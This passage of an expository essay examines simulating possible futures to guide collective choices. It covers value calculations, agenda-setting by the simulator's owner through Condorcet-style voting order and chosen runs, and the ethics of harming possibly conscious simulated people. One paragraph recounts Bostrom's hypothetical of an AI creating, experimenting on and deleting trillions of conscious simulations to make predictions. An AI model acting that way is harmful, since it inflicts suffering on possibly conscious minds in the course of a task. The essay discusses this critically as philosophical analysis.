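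MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, illustrates the potential stakes with a calculation. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, and that if it survives, the future will be 10 per cent as good as it could be. Guaranteeing survival would gain 20 per cent of 10 per cent, or 2 per cent of the value of the best feasible future. Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would gain 80 per cent of the missing 90 per cent, or 72 per cent, which is 36 times as much.

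The 10 per cent figure is itself a score, so it depends on the weights someone chooses. If a future in which humanity survives would be 90 per cent as good as the best possible one, removing the danger to survival gains 18 per cent and perfecting the future gains only 8 per cent. MacAskill says his figures are illustrative, though close to his own views, and that improving the future may be much harder than protecting it.

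He would aim for what he calls viatopia, an intermediate state from which society can find its own way to a very good future. "Committing today to some particular vision would be a great mistake", he writes, because people have almost no idea what the best futures would be like. According to Forethought, viatopia might include a low risk of catastrophe, a wide range of futures still within reach, and public debate in which better arguments tend to win. The long reflection is one version of viatopia.

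The two futures at the start of this section show how valuable it can be to leave a choice open. Someone who thinks the 60 per cent and 40 per cent weights are equally likely to be right would value the richer future at 60 on average and the freer one at 57.5. If later generations learned which weights were right and chose accordingly, the average would be 62.5, so waiting is worthwhile if it loses less than 2.5 points. The gain is small because neither future is a disaster under either set of weights. It could be enormous if one of them involved something like slavery that people had not yet recognised as wrong.

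Laws with an expiry date are one practical way to keep a choice open. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should lapse after 19 years, so that the dead could not rule the living. Forethought suggests that some future laws could expire after a set amount of computing instead, presumably because a society of very fast AIs might do centuries of thinking in one year. But somebody would need enough power to stop a government from ignoring the expiry date.

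### Whoever runs the simulator sets the agenda

The owner of a simulator could influence all these ways of choosing without voting. The owner decides which futures to run, and a joint project that never simulates its own closure will never find that closing is the best option. The owner also decides which runs people see, and a selection of genuine runs can badly mislead them, as the lending example showed.

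Even the order in which people compare futures can decide the result. The Marquis de Condorcet described the reason in 1785. Here the voters form three equal groups:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Richer | Freer | More equal |
| B | Freer | More equal | Richer |
| C | More equal | Richer | Freer |

Two thirds of voters prefer the richer future to the freer one, two thirds prefer the freer to the more equal, and two thirds prefer the more equal to the richer. If the first vote is between richer and freer, the richer future wins and then loses to the more equal one. If the first vote is between freer and more equal, the richer future wins the second. If the first vote is between more equal and richer, the freer future wins the second. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose any of the three futures, even if everyone votes honestly.

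Changing the scoring is a less obvious method. In the first example, the owner could change the winner by lowering the default weight on income from 50 to 45 per cent, and few users would notice.

Openness would help with much of this. If the owner published the code, the runs and the weights, critics could score the same futures by their own standards and run the ones the owner left out. A parliament could let each party choose some of the runs members watch and draw the rest at random. Forethought proposes an independent agency to rate AI models on several criteria, including whether they make true but misleading statements. Competing simulators would also expose some mistakes, because their owners would have to explain why the predictions differed.

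Published code is little use to critics who can't afford to run it, and a joint project might own most of the chips. Publishing an accurate model of society would also give it to anyone planning a coup. Even if ten honest simulators agreed about every event in both futures, people would still have to decide how much weight to give each event.

### Could a bad run hurt anyone?

If a simulation of the richer future were detailed enough, the people the security service arrested might really suffer. Nick Bostrom calls such harm "mind crime" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines an AI that creates trillions of conscious simulations to learn about human psychology, experiments on them, and destroys them when they are no longer useful. An AI might do this without cruelty, only to make accurate predictions.

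The number of simulated people harmed could be very large. In the lending example, the government simulated 1,000 futures under each policy, and 35 of the 2,000 ended in a banking collapse. If the country has 10 million people, 350 million simulated people live through a collapse. Switching from loose to strict rules reduces the real risk from 3 per cent to 0.5 per cent, which spares 250,000 real people on average, or one for every 1,400 simulated people who live through a collapse. If a collapse would harm a conscious simulated person as much as a real one, the test does more harm than good unless the chance that the simulated people are conscious is below about 0.07 per cent.

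A supporter could reply that governments already test policies on real people, who suffer when the policies fail. This is a better reply than saying that most of the runs go well and contain billions of pleasant lives, since few people would let a scientist raise children for a dangerous experiment just because most of them would have happy childhoods. Saad notes that simulated tests could sometimes be more ethical than real ones, by reducing the participants' suffering or letting them consent. For example, volunteers might agree to let researchers run emulations of their brains. Each emulation would remember agreeing, though it might change its mind if the simulation went badly.

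If the people in a simulation run are conscious and have plans for the next day, deleting them looks a lot like killing them, even if they don't feel it happen. Pausing and saving the run seems less serious, because somebody could restart it. But a promise to restart every run would be expensive to keep, and restarting a terrible one might be worse than leaving it off.

People could also do all this by accident. Saad thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that large simulations with conscious minds become feasible within a century, if technological progress continues. If they do become feasible, he thinks there is about a 40 per cent chance that people will run thousands of them without believing that the minds are conscious. The combined chance is about 24 per cent. Asking the simulated people might not help, because their silence would prove little. Forethought expects companies that own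 digital minds to train them not to demand rights, since the companies profit from their work.

### The sceptics' answer

Some philosophers think that a simulated person can't suffer. John Searle argued in 1980 that simulating a mind doesn't produce one, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't leave anyone wet. Supporters of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the physical structure of a system, argue that an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness, whatever program it ran.

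The usual reply is that some simulations do produce the real thing. A simulated calculator, for example, gives correct sums. The two sides disagree about whether a mind is more like rain or more like arithmetic. David Chalmers supports the comparison with arithmetic by imagining that surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. She would go on behaving as before and saying she could see colours. It would be strange if her experience had faded without her noticing.

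This argument supports consciousness in a machine that works like a brain in detail. It gives much weaker support for consciousness in a language model that describes a nurse's grief after reading millions of descriptions of grief. Saad similarly doubts that any existing computer technology is clearly of the right kind to produce consciousness, and regards brain emulations and brain-like chips as better candidates. So today's simulated survey respondents are a minor worry compared with the detailed minds that a superintelligence might create. To ignore the harm to those minds in the lending example, a sceptic would have to be more than 99.9 per cent sure that they were not conscious, and nobody understands consciousness well enough to be that sure.

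### Keeping simulated people simple

Modellers could avoid the problem by making simulated people too simple to have minds. Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that an AI should have a test that approves a simulation only when the simulation certainly contains no person. The test could reject many harmless simulations, as long as it never approved one that contained a person. Nobody has such a test for complicated programs, but everyone can agree about the simplest cases, such as a depositor in the earlier bank-run model, who consists of a single number and is not a person.

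At present this would reduce accuracy only slightly. Hundreds of extra facts about each person hardly brought the digital twins' answers closer to those of the real people. A model of a bank run can work well with one number per depositor, if those numbers are right.

Leaving detailed minds out of a simulation would probably reduce its accuracy more for a future unlike anything in the data. A modeller can't learn from past bank runs how depositors would behave after AI had taken their jobs, but a detailed simulated mind might work it out. Extra accuracy is especially valuable when a choice is permanent, so if only conscious minds could provide it, a government would be most tempted to create them when making such a choice.

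Modellers could compromise by simulating most people coarsely and adding detail only for the few whose decisions matter, such as the head of the central bank. They could also ask a detailed mind one question instead of making it live through ten years of poverty. Coherent extrapolated volition leaves less room for such compromises, because the AI has to predict how billions of people would think after learning and reflecting far more than they have. If it could do that only by simulating their thoughts in full, it would have to create those people to find out what they wanted.
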